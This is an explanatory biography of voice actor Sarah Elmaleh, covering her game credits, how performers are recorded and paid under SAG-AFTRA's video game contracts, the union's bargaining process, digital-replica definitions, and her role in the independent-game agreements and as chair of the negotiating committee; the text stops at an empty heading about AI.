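# Sarah Elmaleh: voice actor and chair of SAG-AFTRA's video game negotiating committee

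## What do actors do in video games, and how does their union contract work?

Sarah Elmaleh is an American actor, voice director and consultant who works mainly in video games. Her website lists *Fortnite*, *Halo Infinite* and the independent game *Gone Home* among her best-known credits. She chaired the committee that bargained with the large game companies for performers between 2022 and 2025, including during an 11-month strike over artificial intelligence. NPR and Reuters quoted her as the strike ended.

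### The work

Much of the acting in video games is voice work. The actor stands at a microphone in a booth and reads lines while a director listens and asks for changes. Studios book this work by the session, and an actor often plays several characters in one. SAG-AFTRA, the performers' union, listed rates in its 2019 to 2022 wage table for a one-hour booking with one voice, a four-hour day with up to three voices, and a six-hour day with six to ten voices.

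Besides dialogue, game actors record the noises characters make when they jump, fall, get hit and die. Actors call these sounds efforts, and they are hard on the throat. SAG-AFTRA's *Interactive Media Agreement Producer Guide & FAQ* classifies work that risks damage or undue strain to the voice as "vocal stress". Its examples include death sounds, battle cries, creature noises and long stretches of whispering. For games by small independent teams, SAG-AFTRA's *Tiered Budget Independent Interactive Media Agreement 2025 Rate Sheet* limits such sessions to two hours, at the same rate as an ordinary four-hour day. Elmaleh thinks of efforts as vocal stunt work. In GamesBeat's *How SAG-AFTRA union views AI and gaming negotiations*, an interview from the time of the 2024 Game Developers Conference, she said that some performers avoid game jobs because of the physical toll. But she loves performing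 and directing efforts because she finds moments of character in them.

Actors also record the background chatter that keeps a market square or battlefield from sounding empty. The trade calls it "omnies" or "walla", and the listener can't match the voices to any one character. A shopkeeper who greets the player with a few stock phrases is instead an "atmospheric voice". The union's guide uses that term only for characters who have no more than 300 scripted words and do not advance the main story.

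In performance capture, performers wear suits fitted with sensors that track movement, gesture and facial expression, and animators use the data to make a character move, as TRT World's *Can AI replace humans behind your favorite game characters?* describes. Many are stunt performers. Others are actors who also voice the character, as Elmaleh did for the player's character in *Anthem*, a science-fiction shooter.

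### From the booth to the game

Unlike film actors, who normally read the script before the first day of shooting, game actors often start work without having read it. "We don't get scripts in advance," Elmaleh told GamesBeat, adding that performers learn little about a project in general.

Actors may get barely any context for their scenes, partly because games change a great deal while a studio is making them. Kotaku, reporting on the contract talks in autumn 2023, described developers who fit recordings into a project whose scope keeps shifting and who give performance low priority when managing costs. An actor may get only a handful of sessions, and usually only the most expensive or best-run productions pay for new recordings after a rewrite. Another reason is that publishers keep unannounced games secret, and many productions use code names. When the union went on strike in 2024, its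 members could look up a game by code name to learn whether the strike applied to it.

The form of a game also makes it harder to give actors context. SAG-AFTRA defines an interactive program as one whose sequence or presentation the user can alter in real time. Lines may therefore not play in the order an actor reads them, and the player may never trigger some of them.

This makes the recording session very important for the performer. Elmaleh described how an actor, seeing a line for the first time in the booth, can object that the character, or a person of that background, would not say it. The actor and director can then fix the line on the spot, but they mostly lose that chance once the session ends.

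An actor's recorded performance is stored as a set of files. Editors clean up the sound, cut it, change its pitch or stitch takes together, and animators do similar work on movement data. The actor doesn't own the files. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. for Interactive* (2024), a bulletin about the union's contract for independent games, told members that the employer legally owns everything they create on a project. Kotaku wrote that companies can come to see performances "merely as assets", things to extract and insert as needed.

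A studio can use a stored asset outside the game for which the actor made it. This is called "integration" in the contract when an excerpt of a performance goes into another game, and "reuse" when the material appears in a television show, film or commercial. Instead of residuals, the repeat payments familiar from film and television, actors get a supplement based on the number of sessions they worked on the game, and only for work that appears in the finished product. Most performers work fewer than about seven sessions, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Comparison of Union and Employer Proposals as of May 2, 2025* (2025), a chart the union drew up during the talks.

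According to the same chart, the employers claim that they lose track of performances during development, apart from voice work and the visual performances in cinematics, the scripted film-like scenes between stretches of play. If that is right, a performer is unlikely to know where a captured roll or sword stroke was used. Omar Zaki, a stunt performer who was on a picket line in October 2024, feared that companies could use the computer data from his performances "in perpetuity" without his permission, as he said in WYSU's *Performers and video game companies reach deal that ends nearly yearlong strike* (2025), a report by NPR.

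### The union and its contract

SAG-AFTRA, the Screen Actors Guild-American Federation of Television and Radio Artists, represents about 160,000 people in the United States, including screen actors, broadcasters, dancers, stunt performers, puppeteers and recording artists. News reports in June 2025 said roughly 2,600 video game workers were under the union's contract, a figure that KFI AM 640's *Unionized Video Game Performers Reach Tentative Labor Deal* (2025) attributed to the union. Outlook Respawn described these workers as voice actors, stunt performers, and performance capture and motion capture actors.

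Their main contract is the Interactive Media Agreement, or IMA. It sets minimum pay, which the union calls "scale", along with overtime, rest breaks, safety rules and employer contributions to health and retirement funds. Performers can negotiate higher pay for themselves. The contract covers many kinds of work. SAG-AFTRA's *Interactive Media Agreement (Video Games)* (2024), the order that began the 2024 strike, lists singing, dancing, stand-in work, rehearsals and imitating another person's voice alongside acting, stunts and capture.

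A company joins the IMA by signing a letter of adherence, in which it accepts all the terms. Companies that want experienced actors have a strong reason to sign, because the union forbids its members to work for employers that have not. A company that has signed may still hire a qualified professional who is not in the union. It then files a report, and the job is the performer's first step towards membership.

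Many companies have signed the IMA, but only a few negotiate it. The contract's own term for them is a "convenience bargaining group", meaning companies that bargain jointly because it is easier than holding separate talks. In September 2023 SAG-AFTRA listed nine:

- Activision Productions
- Blindlight
- Disney Character Voices
- Electronic Arts Productions
- Formosa Interactive
- Insomniac Games
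- Take 2 Productions
- VoiceWorks Productions
- WB Games

By the final deal in July 2025, TRT World listed Llama Productions in place of VoiceWorks. Some of these companies are publishers or belong to one. Others, such as Formosa and Blindlight, provide recording and production services to game studios.

The IMA is one of several SAG-AFTRA video game agreements. *Interactive / Video Game Media Agreements* lists one for independent games with budgets from $250,000 to $30 million, one for games translated into English, and waivers for students and for game jams, events where teams build a game from scratch. The newest, from November 2026, lets developers hire union actors for a demo before they have found a publisher, but it doesn't cover crowdfunded games, according to VGC's *Union actors could appear in early game demos, under new SAG-AFTRA plan* (2026).

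### How a contract is made

An IMA lasts for a fixed term, after which the two sides must agree on a new one. The previous contract was due to expire on November 7, 2022. Replacing it took until July 2025, which is unusually long, but the talks went through all the usual stages.

To prepare for contract negotiations, the union holds what it calls wages and working conditions meetings, where performers say what is wrong with the current terms and what they want from the next ones. Elmaleh told GamesBeat that these meetings are how members take part directly in deciding what the union proposes. A negotiating committee of working performers, chaired by an unpaid volunteer, then turns the results into proposals with help from union staff.

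Elmaleh's committee and the game companies' bargaining group deliberate in separate rooms, and lawyers carry messages between them. This frustrated her in 2024, because she wanted to know how the companies hoped to use AI so that the committee could write terms to fit. Each round of talks lasts several days, and the two sides had held five by September 2023, almost a year into negotiations.

Much of the bargaining consists of edits to a shared text, as the union's chart from May 2025 shows. The employers made an offer on April 30, and two days later the committee sent back a counterproposal with its additions and deletions marked in the employers' wording. Some clauses are marked "TA", for tentative agreement, which means that both sides accept the clause if they settle the rest. In others, the two sides disagree over a few words. For instance, the committee struck "in lieu of that Performer"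 from one definition because the employers would not explain why they needed the phrase.

If talks stall, the union can ask its members to vote on a strike authorization, which allows its leaders to call a strike but does not start one. The negotiating committee and the national board, the union's governing body, both wanted this permission before bargaining resumed at the end of September 2023. Ballot instructions went out on September 5, voting closed on September 25, and 98% voted yes. Ten months of further talks followed, and in spring 2024 Elmaleh said the vote had already produced some movement from the companies. In July 2024 the board authorized Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's national executive director and chief negotiator, to call a strike with the committee's advice. The committee's advice was unanimous, and the strike began on July 26.

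Negotiators have a tentative agreement on the whole contract once they settle the last open point. They reached that stage on June 9, 2025, and the union suspended the strike two days later. To become binding, the deal still needed approval from the national board, which gave it in a special session on June 12, and then from the members. According to Graphic Policy's *The SAG-AFTRA National Board Approves the Interactive Media Agreement* (2025), the union planned to publish the full terms on June 18, hold information meetings, and keep voting open until July 9. GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA union members approve end of strike with game firms over AI* (2025) reported that members voted online or by post and that an outside election company certified the count. The members approved the contract with 95.04% in favor.

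The new IMA took effect immediately, but its official term was backdated to cover the gap before it. *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*, by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, gives the term as November 8, 2022 to October 31, 2028. Performers had about three years under the new terms before the next round of negotiations.

### What a digital replica is

In these talks, a digital replica is a software copy of an actor's voice. Suppose an actor records the lines of a city guard. Six months later, the writers add a flood to the story, and the guard now has to warn the player that the bridge is out. The studio can call the actor back for another session, or it can find a stored line that will do and trim it to fit, which is ordinary editing. It can also make a digital replica by feeding the recordings to software that copies the actor's voice and generates the new warning, although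 the actor never said those words.

SAG-AFTRA's 2024 bulletin defines a replica as a digital version of a performance that can independently generate new material which the performer did not record. A stored recording, even a heavily edited one, is not a replica because it cannot generate new material. Generative AI is a broader term for systems that learn patterns from data and use them to produce content. Such a system might produce a voice for a guard that doesn't belong to any particular person.

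The current IMA distinguishes between vocal digital replicas, which generate new speech or sounds in a performer's voice, and visual ones, which generate new performances by the performer in scripted cinematic scenes. In both cases, the result must be objectively identifiable as that performer, including in the role of a character. The contract has a separate category, with different rules, for replicas that a company makes from material recorded outside the union's game contracts or by typing a performer's name into a generative system. Noise reduction, pitch adjustment and the usual animation tools fall outside these definitions, so a studio can keep using them without asking the actor.

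## How did Sarah Elmaleh go from the stage to leading roles in games?

Elmaleh studied ballet from age three until fourteen, when an injury put her leg in a brace and kept her from dancing for a year. Her mother encouraged her to try acting instead, and her high school had an excellent theater department. The voice actor Crispin Freeman wrote in *Interview with Sarah Elmaleh, Part 1* (2020) that she credits her teachers there with her work ethic and with showing her how much honesty acting requires.

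She was also playing a lot of video games, especially LucasArts adventure games from the 1990s. Elmaleh, a big *Star Wars* fan, was amazed to learn that Mark Hamill, who had played Luke Skywalker, also voiced the villain Adrian Ripburger in one of these games, *Full Throttle*. The two characters sounded nothing alike, and she became fascinated with how Hamill had changed his voice. According to Freeman, she wanted to try voice acting for games from then on.

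At Wesleyan University in Connecticut, she acted in plays and radio dramas. She felt the radio work drew on her childhood experience of games, both the LucasArts adventures and the role-playing games of the Canadian studio BioWare. The journalist Simon Parkin writes in *Sarah Elmaleh, voice actor (Fortnite, Halo Infinite, Gears of War 5)* that she spent part of her studies at the British American Drama Academy in Oxford. She graduated in 2007.

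### New York

After university, Elmaleh moved to Brooklyn and worked for a few years as a stage actor. She also pursued film and television work. Polygamer's *Voice actor Sarah Elmaleh* lists her radio dramas and an on-screen credit in *Hey Ash, Whatcha Playin'?*, a comedy web series about video games. She preferred auditioning for voice roles because she found those auditions more relaxed and playful than others.

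In New York she also got to know game developers. She worked at *Kill Screen*, a magazine about games and culture, and read academic and trade writing about game development to understand the medium and the people she hoped to work with. According to Parkin, she decided during this period to commit herself to games.

Some of Elmaleh's early voice work was for mods, which are additions to a published game that players make and share. She voiced characters in a mod for *Dragon Age: Origins*, a fantasy role-playing game by BioWare, years before the studio hired her.

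Her credits in commercial games go back to 2011. Many of the early ones were adventure games by small teams, a kind of game she had loved as a child. Her profile at the Game Audio Network Guild, an association for people who work in game sound, lists *Gemini Rue*, *Primordia*, *A Golden Wake* and two games in the *Blackwell* series. In *Resonance* (2012) she played Anna Castellanos, one of the main characters.

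Elmaleh became known among players of independent games as the voice of Katie Greenbriar in *Gone Home*, which came out in 2013, although Kotaku dates it to 2012. The player controls Katie, a young woman back from a long trip, as she explores her family's empty house and works out from letters and other belongings what has happened to her parents and sister.

### Los Angeles and an agent

In 2015 Elmaleh moved from Brooklyn to Los Angeles to work on AAA games (big-budget games from large publishers). Many of the studios that record these games are there. According to Freeman's *Interview with Sarah Elmaleh, Part 2*, Elmaleh moved after trying theater, film and television and deciding that games were her real passion.

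To get into these games, Elmaleh needed an agent who could put her forward for auditions that studios do not advertise. Kotaku reported that a referral from Jennifer Hale led to an agent in California and then to more AAA work, including *Anthem*. Hale voices the female Commander Shepard, the hero of BioWare's science-fiction series *Mass Effect*, and her work was one of the reasons Elmaleh wanted to join the industry. Elmaleh coaches actors one-on-one, mainly through Skillshub, a training venture of Hale's.

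Her credits from these years include *Call of Duty: Black Ops III* (2015), and *Uncharted 4* and *Final Fantasy XV* (both 2016). In *For Honor* (2017), a fighting game about knights, Vikings and samurai, she voiced the female Raider, one of the Vikings.

She kept acting in independent games. She played Tamitha in *Pyre* (2017) and Rose in *Where the Water Tastes Like Wine* (2018), and had a part in *Exapunks* (2018). She worked on the last two under the union's new low-budget agreement, which she had helped to create.

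### *Anthem*

*Anthem*, released in February 2019, was an online shooter in which players flew armored suits over a hostile planet, alone or with friends. Each player controlled a Freelancer, a pilot who takes on dangerous jobs. Elmaleh had been a fan of BioWare since *Knights of the Old Republic*, its *Star Wars* role-playing game, and called the part a dream come true.

Players could give the Freelancer a male or a female voice. According to Sarah Elmaleh's *Anthem* page, she provided the female voice and did all of the character's performance capture, so the male Freelancer's captured movements were presumably hers too.

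Between missions, players went back to Fort Tarsis, a walled settlement, and talked to the people there. The game showed most of the captured scenes through the Freelancer's eyes, so players did not see Elmaleh's character, and these scenes used mainly her voice. A few scenes showed the Freelancer from outside, and for these the animators also used Elmaleh's body movements and sometimes her face.

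BioWare captured several actors at once, and Elmaleh wore a capture suit even for scenes in which she is mostly invisible, so that the people playing the residents of Fort Tarsis had someone to act with. She worked with them over many months and helped establish how their characters got on with the Freelancer. She has said that her start in theater shaped her ideas about collaboration, and this part of the job was closer to rehearsing a play than to reading lines alone in a booth. New York University's Game Center, which teaches game design, invited her to discuss the method in public with Caroline Livingstone, who had directed actors on BioWare's *Dragon Age* and *Mass Effect* games.

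The other actors' faces mattered more because players looked straight at them during conversations. According to 3Lateral's *Anthem* (2019), BioWare sent its capture data to Cubic Motion, which turned it into facial animation for all the major characters.

Elmaleh also spent many hours recording in the booth. The Freelancer could be playful in one scene and grave in the next, but still had to sound like the same person. To manage this, she concentrated on what was at stake for the character and on the character's relationship with whoever she was talking to.

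Elmaleh told Kotaku in 2023 that she had worked more sessions on *Anthem* than on any other project. Patrick Michalak, who worked at BioWare before he became a dialogue coordinator at Insomniac Games, said they spent "hundreds of hours" together in voice and capture sessions. That figure comes from a testimonial on her website, so it may be generous, but even a small part of it would be far more than the handful of sessions game actors often get.

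#### Trouble at the studio

*Anthem* did badly. In April 2019 Kotaku published an investigation based on interviews with 19 people who had worked on the game or close to it. BioWare had spent nearly seven years on it but only entered full production in the last 18 months. The lead writer left in early 2016, and his successors restarted the story from scratch. Plans for several cities shrank to a single fort. Staff described depression and anxiety, and many said they or their colleagues had taken weeks or months of leave on doctors' orders because of stress.

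Elmaleh gave an interview to Variety shortly afterwards, and PlayStation LifeStyle's *Anthem Voice Actor On The Need For Unionization In Games* reproduced parts of it. She said she had loved working with everyone on the performances and was proud of the result, and that the story and characters had "evolved over the years". But she also felt "pain that they should have to suffer so much" to make something fun for other people.

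Her good experience is compatible with what the developers told Kotaku. Actors come in for sessions and then go home, and Elmaleh said there were many people on the project she never met. She talked about unions rather than defending how the studio had made the game, and said that game developers, who design systems for a living, were well suited to finding a better way to work. At the time she was still recording lines for a planned update.

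#### Reviews

Critics were much kinder to the acting in *Anthem* than to the game itself. When Kotaku's investigation appeared, the game had a score of 55 out of 100 on Metacritic, a website that averages reviews. No BioWare game had scored lower since the company was founded in 1995. Reviewers complained about bugs, repetition and a lack of things to do.

Chad Sapieha, who reviewed the game for Canada's National Post, also found it repetitive, but he praised the storytelling. He called Elmaleh "instantly likeable" and wrote that she gave the hero "roguishness, confidence, friendliness and authentic wit". RPGFan's *Anthem* (2019) was harsher. Its reviewer thought the game had turned BioWare's strengths in story and character into weaknesses, although "some decent character moments" helped to rescue it. This suggests that good performances did not make up for the writing and structure around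 them.

*Anthem*'s publisher, Electronic Arts, shut down the game's servers on January 12, 2026. The game did not work without them, so Elmaleh's largest role now survives only in recordings. In TechRadar's *All those moments will be lost in time, like tears in rain* (2026), a player says goodbye to the other Freelancers with their motto, "Strong alone. Stronger together." Elmaleh had told Kotaku that the motto was one of her favorite lines she had recorded.

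### Soldiers, pilots and the Cube Queen

*Gears 5*, a shooter for Xbox, came out later in 2019. The *Gears* series has a running joke about the Carmines, a family of soldiers who tend to die. Elmaleh played Lizzie, the first woman among them. Sarah Elmaleh's *Gears 5* page says the writers first imagined Lizzie as tough and fierce, but the part changed during recording. The multiplayer mode needed a lot of dialogue, and in those sessions the writers noticed Elmaleh's wilder, sillier choices and wrote more lines like them, which she then built on. Few game actors get enough sessions for this kind of exchange. Lizzie ended up as someone who could be frightened, bloodthirsty or surprised at her own success.

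Elmaleh played Apollyon, the devil's sister, in *Afterparty*, also from 2019, in which two friends try to get out of hell by drinking more than the devil. The next year she had a role in *Spider-Man: Miles Morales* and was one of the voices players could choose for an Imperial pilot in *Star Wars: Squadrons*. She based the pilot on the Mandalorians, the armored warriors of the films and series.

Elmaleh voiced three characters with three different accents in *Halo Infinite* (2021), according to her *Halo* page. Despondent Pyre, an ancient machine that looks after the ring-shaped world where the game takes place, has an upper-class British accent. Nina Kovan is a Russian sniper. Both appear in the story campaign. The third character is an American soldier whose voice players can pick in multiplayer matches.

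Elmaleh's best-known villain is the Cube Queen in *Fortnite*, an online game by Epic Games that changes its story and map every few months. The character first appeared in 2021 as the main enemy of a season. Elmaleh was already a voice director on *Fortnite* when the team offered her the part. Sarah Elmaleh's *Fortnite* page compares the Cube Queen to the great Disney villains and celebrates the fact that she has her own song.

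Elmaleh played Korsica, the head of security at the company the hero is fighting, in *Hi-Fi Rush* (2023), an action game in which everything moves to the beat of the music. By then games had long been the center of her career. *Speak up*, an article in the May 2025 issue of Edge magazine, describes her as one of the first actors who wanted to work in games above all else, when others treated them as a sideline to television or animation. She told the magazine that she still did other kinds of acting because it was "delightful and fun".

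### The crowds of *Spider-Man 2*

Background chatter is among the least prominent work in games, but it became an attraction in *Marvel's Spider-Man 2* (2023). Players usually swing over the game's New York streets too fast to hear anyone, so the developer, Insomniac Games, wanted to give them a reason to stop.

The actor Zeke Alton said that the studio used about 30 actors over several sessions. The studio gave them a situation and let them improvise. The actor Linsay Rousseau said that one prompt was a man talking to a woman. In others, they played couples who had not seen each other for a long time and promised to have one another over. David Errigo Jr., another of the performers, said that they often went for the joke, but that some of what they recorded was ordinary conversation. Elmaleh and these three colleagues described the work in December 2023 for Aftermath's article *As Video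 Game Industry Goes All-In On AI, Workers Race To Secure* (2024). Elmaleh spoke of the actors as "they", so she may not have taken part.

The studio recorded more distant voices in groups. An Insomniac audio designer posted a video of one session, in which the actors talk while walking in circles. They improvised their lines here too, according to GamesRadar+'s *Marvel's Spider-Man 2 developer created the sounds of New York City* (2023), but the studio sometimes gave them plot points so the crowd could gossip about what Spider-Man had been doing.

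Players posted videos in which they stood still and listened to passers-by, including two people discussing how to moisturize a baby. Elmaleh said she had never seen so much love for background characters, which she credited to the actors' own humor and quirks.

### Directing other actors

A voice director runs the recording session. Game actors often arrive without having read the script, so the director tells them who their character is talking to, how far away that person is and what has just happened. The director also decides when a take is good enough to move on. Actors in the same conversation may record weeks apart, so the director has to remember how the other actor's lines sounded. Loud scenes are usually recorded last because they tire the actor's voice.

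Elmaleh came to this work after about a decade as an actor. She offers it as part of a wider consulting business for developers. She says the consulting can begin while a studio is still deciding whether its game needs voices. Some clients want advice on planning and union rules, while others hire her to cast and direct the actors.

Elmaleh did nearly all of this on *The Red Lantern*, a dogsledding game by Timberline Studio. She oversaw the recording from start to finish, cast the game and directed its star, Ashly Burch. She was also the voice director of *The Wreck*, another independent game. Her website calls her the "consulting voice producer" of *Goodbye Volcano High*, a story about teenage dinosaurs by the Montreal studio KO_OP, which suggests a more limited role, advising on the recording without necessarily directing it.

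*Fortnite* is Elmaleh's main big-budget work as a director. Since spring 2021 she has directed voices for its trailers, its audio logs and the live events that players around the world watch together inside the game. Her *Fortnite* page highlights the finale of the game's second chapter, in which she directed Troy Baker and Mara Junot. She also voiced the finale's villain, the Cube Queen.

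## How did she come to chair the union's negotiating committee?

In 2014 IndieCade, a festival of independent games, asked Elmaleh to handle Game Maker Relations. She had attended the festival since 2011 and was still living in New York. According to Elmaleh's *IndieCade* page, she was the main contact for every team showing a game that year. She passed on practical information, dealt with questions and complaints, and collected the material IndieCade needed to promote the games.

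The next year she ran a tent for sponsored talks, and in 2016 she became director and co-host of the festival's awards show. IndieCade's *Festival 2025* (2025) lists her as one of three hosts for the ceremony in January 2026.

### A conference in eight languages

While working for IndieCade, Elmaleh met a developer who struggled to communicate with her in English. She also read a blog post by Rami Ismail, a Dutch-Egyptian developer and half of the studio Vlambeer, about the dominance of English in the games industry. She contacted Ismail and offered to help him do something about it.

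Ismail explained the problem in Engadget's *The online conference that might change video games for good* (2019). Programming languages use English words such as "if", "then" and "while", so English speakers can guess what a line of code does, but other people have to memorize the words as abstract commands. The available tools may also not support Arabic or Cyrillic script. Language barriers and visa problems keep many developers away from conferences and the games press, where others learn the trade and find publishers. Ismail also listed problems that translation can't fix, such as the sanctions that stop Iranian developers from using American payment services.

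He and Elmaleh tried out their idea at the Games for Change festival in New York in 2015. The full conference, gamedev.world, took place online from June 21 to 23, 2019. It was free to watch, and speakers didn't have to travel. They gave their talks in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Japanese, Portuguese, Russian or Spanish, and the organizers provided live translations into the other seven languages.

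The organizers had planned 48 hours of talks and discussions but ended up with 24 hours and 34 speakers. Ismail told Engadget beforehand that live captions in so many languages required a production on the scale of a multinational broadcast. In GamesBeat's *GameDev.World pulls off a historic global online game conference in 8 languages*, he later called the event "both really rough and really good" and compared it to a promising test version of a game.

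Elmaleh did whatever needed doing, according to the *gamedev.world* page on her website. She drafted the English text of the invitations to speakers, dealt with sponsors and sent invoices. She also helped choose the program and is proudest of the talks she found among the submissions and fought to include. In 2020, after the pandemic forced the Game Developers Conference to cancel, gamedev.world held a stream that raised over $80,000 for developers who had lost money.

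### The 2016–17 strike

In 2015, SAG-AFTRA asked its video game performers to authorize a strike, and Elmaleh, already a member, voted yes. The union wanted extra payments for successful games, safer working conditions and more information about projects before actors accepted a job.

Vocal strain was a large part of the dispute. In 2016 David White, then the union's national executive director, asked California's workplace safety agency to investigate voice recording for games. In his letter, quoted in *Voice actors' union demands better working conditions in new low-budget contract* (Kerr, 2016), White wrote that employers often knew a session would be stressful but did not tell the actor. Union members had also reported that employers kept pushing actors whose voices were audibly in distress.

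The strike began on October 21, 2016, after almost 18 months of talks. According to Game Worker Solidarity, an archive of labor action in the games industry, it targeted 11 companies and covered only games that had gone into production after February 17, 2015. The two sides reached a deal on September 23, 2017, and it passed that November with 90% approval. The deal required employers to be more open about roles and to address vocal stress.

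The union won only part of what it wanted on pay. Performers got the session-based supplement that is still part of the IMA. Unlike the payments the union had asked for, the supplement doesn't grow when a game sells well.

Elmaleh took part in the 2016–17 strike, apparently as an ordinary member. In the summer 2019 issue of its magazine, SAG-AFTRA wrote that the strike had, ironically, led to better relations with the industry. That is the union's view, but the two sides agreed to extend the contract in 2020 without another strike.

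### The low-budget agreement

Elmaleh had a much larger part in writing a contract for independent games. She had hesitated to join the union because few small studios had signed its contracts, so joining would bar her from most of their games. She told Cross (2018), in *SAG-AFTRA's new agreement opens doors for small-budget and indie games*, that her only worry was "missing out on this whole burgeoning space of ambitious artistic expression".

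A small studio that wanted union actors had to use the standard contract, which had higher rates and a four-hour minimum for each session. Elmaleh said independent developers rarely needed that long. The union already had contracts for low-budget and student films. Crispin Freeman, a voice actor who later interviewed Elmaleh about her career, proposed a similar contract for games, and she joined the effort.

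The first version of the contract for small games came out in autumn 2016, just before the strike. SAG-AFTRA (2016) called it the union's first game contract with a residuals structure. The contract also limited vocally stressful sessions to two hours and required producers to tell performers the name of the project, their role and whether the material might be objectionable. The union was demanding much the same from the large companies, and this contract let it put the terms into practice without waiting for them to agree.

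But few games could use the new contract. It covered only games with budgets under $250,000, and CGMagazine's *SAG-AFTRA Voice Actors' Union Negotiating Agreements for Smaller Games* reported that producers could not hire performers for more than six months. Kerr wrote that it was impossible to know whether any developers would sign.

According to her website's *Interactive Low Budget Agreement* page, Elmaleh surveyed developers to learn what they needed and passed their written answers to the union. She also organized a session where developers could talk to the union, and sat in on many one-on-one meetings between developers and union staff. She taught the union's organizers about the games business and explained to developers why actors needed certain protections. She told Cross that she had coordinated consultations with "upwards of twenty" developers, and that union staff had talked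 to others. Ismail also advised on the contract.

The table compares the first version with the one Cross described in October 2018.

| | 2016 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget limit | $250,000 | $1.5 million |
| Ordinary voice session | $825.50 for four hours | $825.50 for four hours, or $412.75 for two |
| Vocally stressful session | Up to two hours, at double pay | $825.50 for two hours, with a break after the first |
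| Performance capture | Only by separate arrangement | $825.50 for eight hours |
| Payment for high sales | A full session fee at 500,000 copies | $206.38 for every 500,000 copies, up to two million |

The two-hour session made the biggest difference for a studio with only a small part to record. Employers had to pay another 15.5% for the performer's health and retirement benefits, which brought the cost of a two-hour session to about $477.

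In return, actors conceded on sales payments. Under the 2018 terms, a game had to sell two million copies before these payments added up to one full session fee, compared with 500,000 under the 2016 version. The union was also willing to negotiate a share of revenue instead.

A union spokesperson confirmed to Cross that developers' feedback had changed the contract. The union had raised the budget limit, restructured the sales payments and removed a time limit, probably the six-month one. Developers of more than 30 games had signed the contract by then. The details of Elmaleh's meetings come from her own website, but Cross also named her, Freeman, Jennifer Hale and Courtenay Taylor among the actors who led the effort.

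Developers who used the contract were pleased with it. Johnnemann Nordhagen, who led *Where the Water Tastes Like Wine*, one of Elmaleh's games, said it had made it feasible for an independent game to hire union actors. The views of developers who decided against it are harder to know, because the union and the press mostly quoted those who had signed.

### Contracts for larger and smaller projects

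By 2024 many independent games cost far more than $1.5 million. That February, SAG-AFTRA introduced a tiered agreement for budgets from $250,000 to $15 million, with different session rates for games under $1 million, from $1 million to $5 million, and above $5 million. Studios could pay the sales bonus in advance at a reduced rate. SAG-AFTRA later extended the agreement to budgets of up to $30 million, as it announced in *New Fourth Tier Opens Up Independent Interactive Media Agreement*.

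As in 2016, the union put terms it was seeking from the large companies into its contract for smaller ones. This time the terms included consent and payment for digital replicas.

Elmaleh was chair by then, and in the announcement she said that "this committee and I" had been proud to introduce the original agreement in 2016. She told GamesBeat that promoting the new agreement was among the union's main goals at the 2024 Game Developers Conference. These statements support giving her some credit as head of the committee, but they don't show which terms were her idea.

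In the same interview, Elmaleh questioned whether actors are too expensive for small studios. She said she had worked with developers at every budget level and thought the barrier was often a developer's willingness to collaborate. Her own career only partly supports this, because she began with mods and raised her rates over time to match the union's, so some of the developers she worked with early on paid less than the union minimum. She accepted that budgets are a constraint and said the union would keep taking feedback on the agreement.

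She also pointed out that many actors in independent games have no contract and just send an invoice. She thought this had become riskier now that software could copy an actor's voice. Newcomers therefore had as much reason as established actors to want a union contract.

The union added two more contracts in March 2025, one for student projects and one for game jams. It was on strike against the large companies, but its members could still work under these and its other independent agreements. More than 180 games were signed to the tiered agreement or the interim agreement for use during the strike, according to Animation Magazine's *SAG-AFTRA Announces New Video Game Agreements for Students and Game Jams* (2025). Elmaleh said in the announcement that the new contracts would let developers get used to working with the union from the first day of their careers.

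The Pre-Funding Pitch agreement of November 2026 covers trailers, playable prototypes and "vertical slices", which are short, polished samples of a planned game. Kerr (2026) reported in *SAG-AFTRA debuts new media agreement covering early prototypes and sizzle reels* that developers may use it only for material made to secure production funding. VGC quoted the union's president, Sean Astin, and its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, on the contract but did not mention Elmaleh. There is no evidence that she helped write the agreement.

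### Script readings, teaching and consulting

In 2018 Elmaleh, Hale and the voice actor Cissy Jones started Specialized Workshops And Actor Tactics, or SWAAT, with the Halp Network, a Los Angeles company. SWAAT offered developers free table reads, in which actors read a script aloud so the writers can hear it. The actors were union members, but the game didn't need a union contract.

This let small studios find bad lines before paying for a recording session. It also let actors comment on a script while the writers could still change it, which actors rarely get to do in games.

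Elmaleh teaches developers as well. Since 2017 she and Freeman have taught game students at the University of Southern California a yearly seminar on working with voice actors, according to her website's *Teaching & Coaching* page. She is also a regular guest at New York University's Game Center. For actors, she teaches the games part of the main voice-over course at Queer Vox, a pay-what-you-can school for queer voice talent founded by the actor JP Karliak, where she is vice principal.

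Teaching is also part of her consulting business. Her website's *Consulting Approach* page says she explains SAG-AFTRA's contracts and payment process to studios and trains their staff, so they can manage without her on the next game. She offers a free first consultation and publishes free guides.

As a result, Elmaleh knew unusually many developers for someone on the union's side. According to her website's *Labor & Community* page, she treats dealings between the union and developers as good-faith exchanges, at least at first. In 2018, she had told Cross of her "unflagging optimism" that actors and independent developers could work out healthy norms together.

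### Becoming chair

Elmaleh told GamesBeat in March 2024 that she had joined the committee "a number of years ago" and was later asked to chair it. She didn't say who asked her or why. Her work on the low-budget agreement is a likely reason, since it had given her years of practice turning the needs of actors and developers into contract terms.

The post is unpaid. As chair, Elmaleh leads the committee's discussions and, during contract talks, leads the performers' side together with the union's professional negotiators. Between negotiations, the committee considers requests for waivers, which are exceptions to the contract for a single production. A studio might, for example, ask to change a rule that doesn't suit the way it records. Elmaleh said the committee can approve a waiver if it creates work for performers and does not set a harmful precedent. She called this an exciting part of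 the job.

It is unclear exactly when she became chair. The voice actor Keythe Farley held the post in 2020, according to *SAG_AFTRA Extends Interactive Media Agreement Two Years* (2020). Under Farley, the committee proposed extending the 2017 contract instead of starting full negotiations. The extension gave performers raises of 3% a year and put off the next full round of talks until 2022. That summer, SAG-AFTRA (2022) reported that its national board had appointed a committee to prepare for the talks, but did not name a chair.

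Elmaleh was chairing the committee by September 2023, when members voted to authorize a strike, and had probably done so since the talks began in 2022. She may have taken over directly from Farley, or someone else may have served in between.

She was still chair after members approved the new contract in July 2025, when she discussed it on the America's Work Force Union Podcast episode *SAG-AFTRA's Sarah Elmaleh on AI, wages and safety in video games*. It is not clear whether she still holds the post in December 2026.

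## What did she argue about AI, and what did the negotiations achieve?

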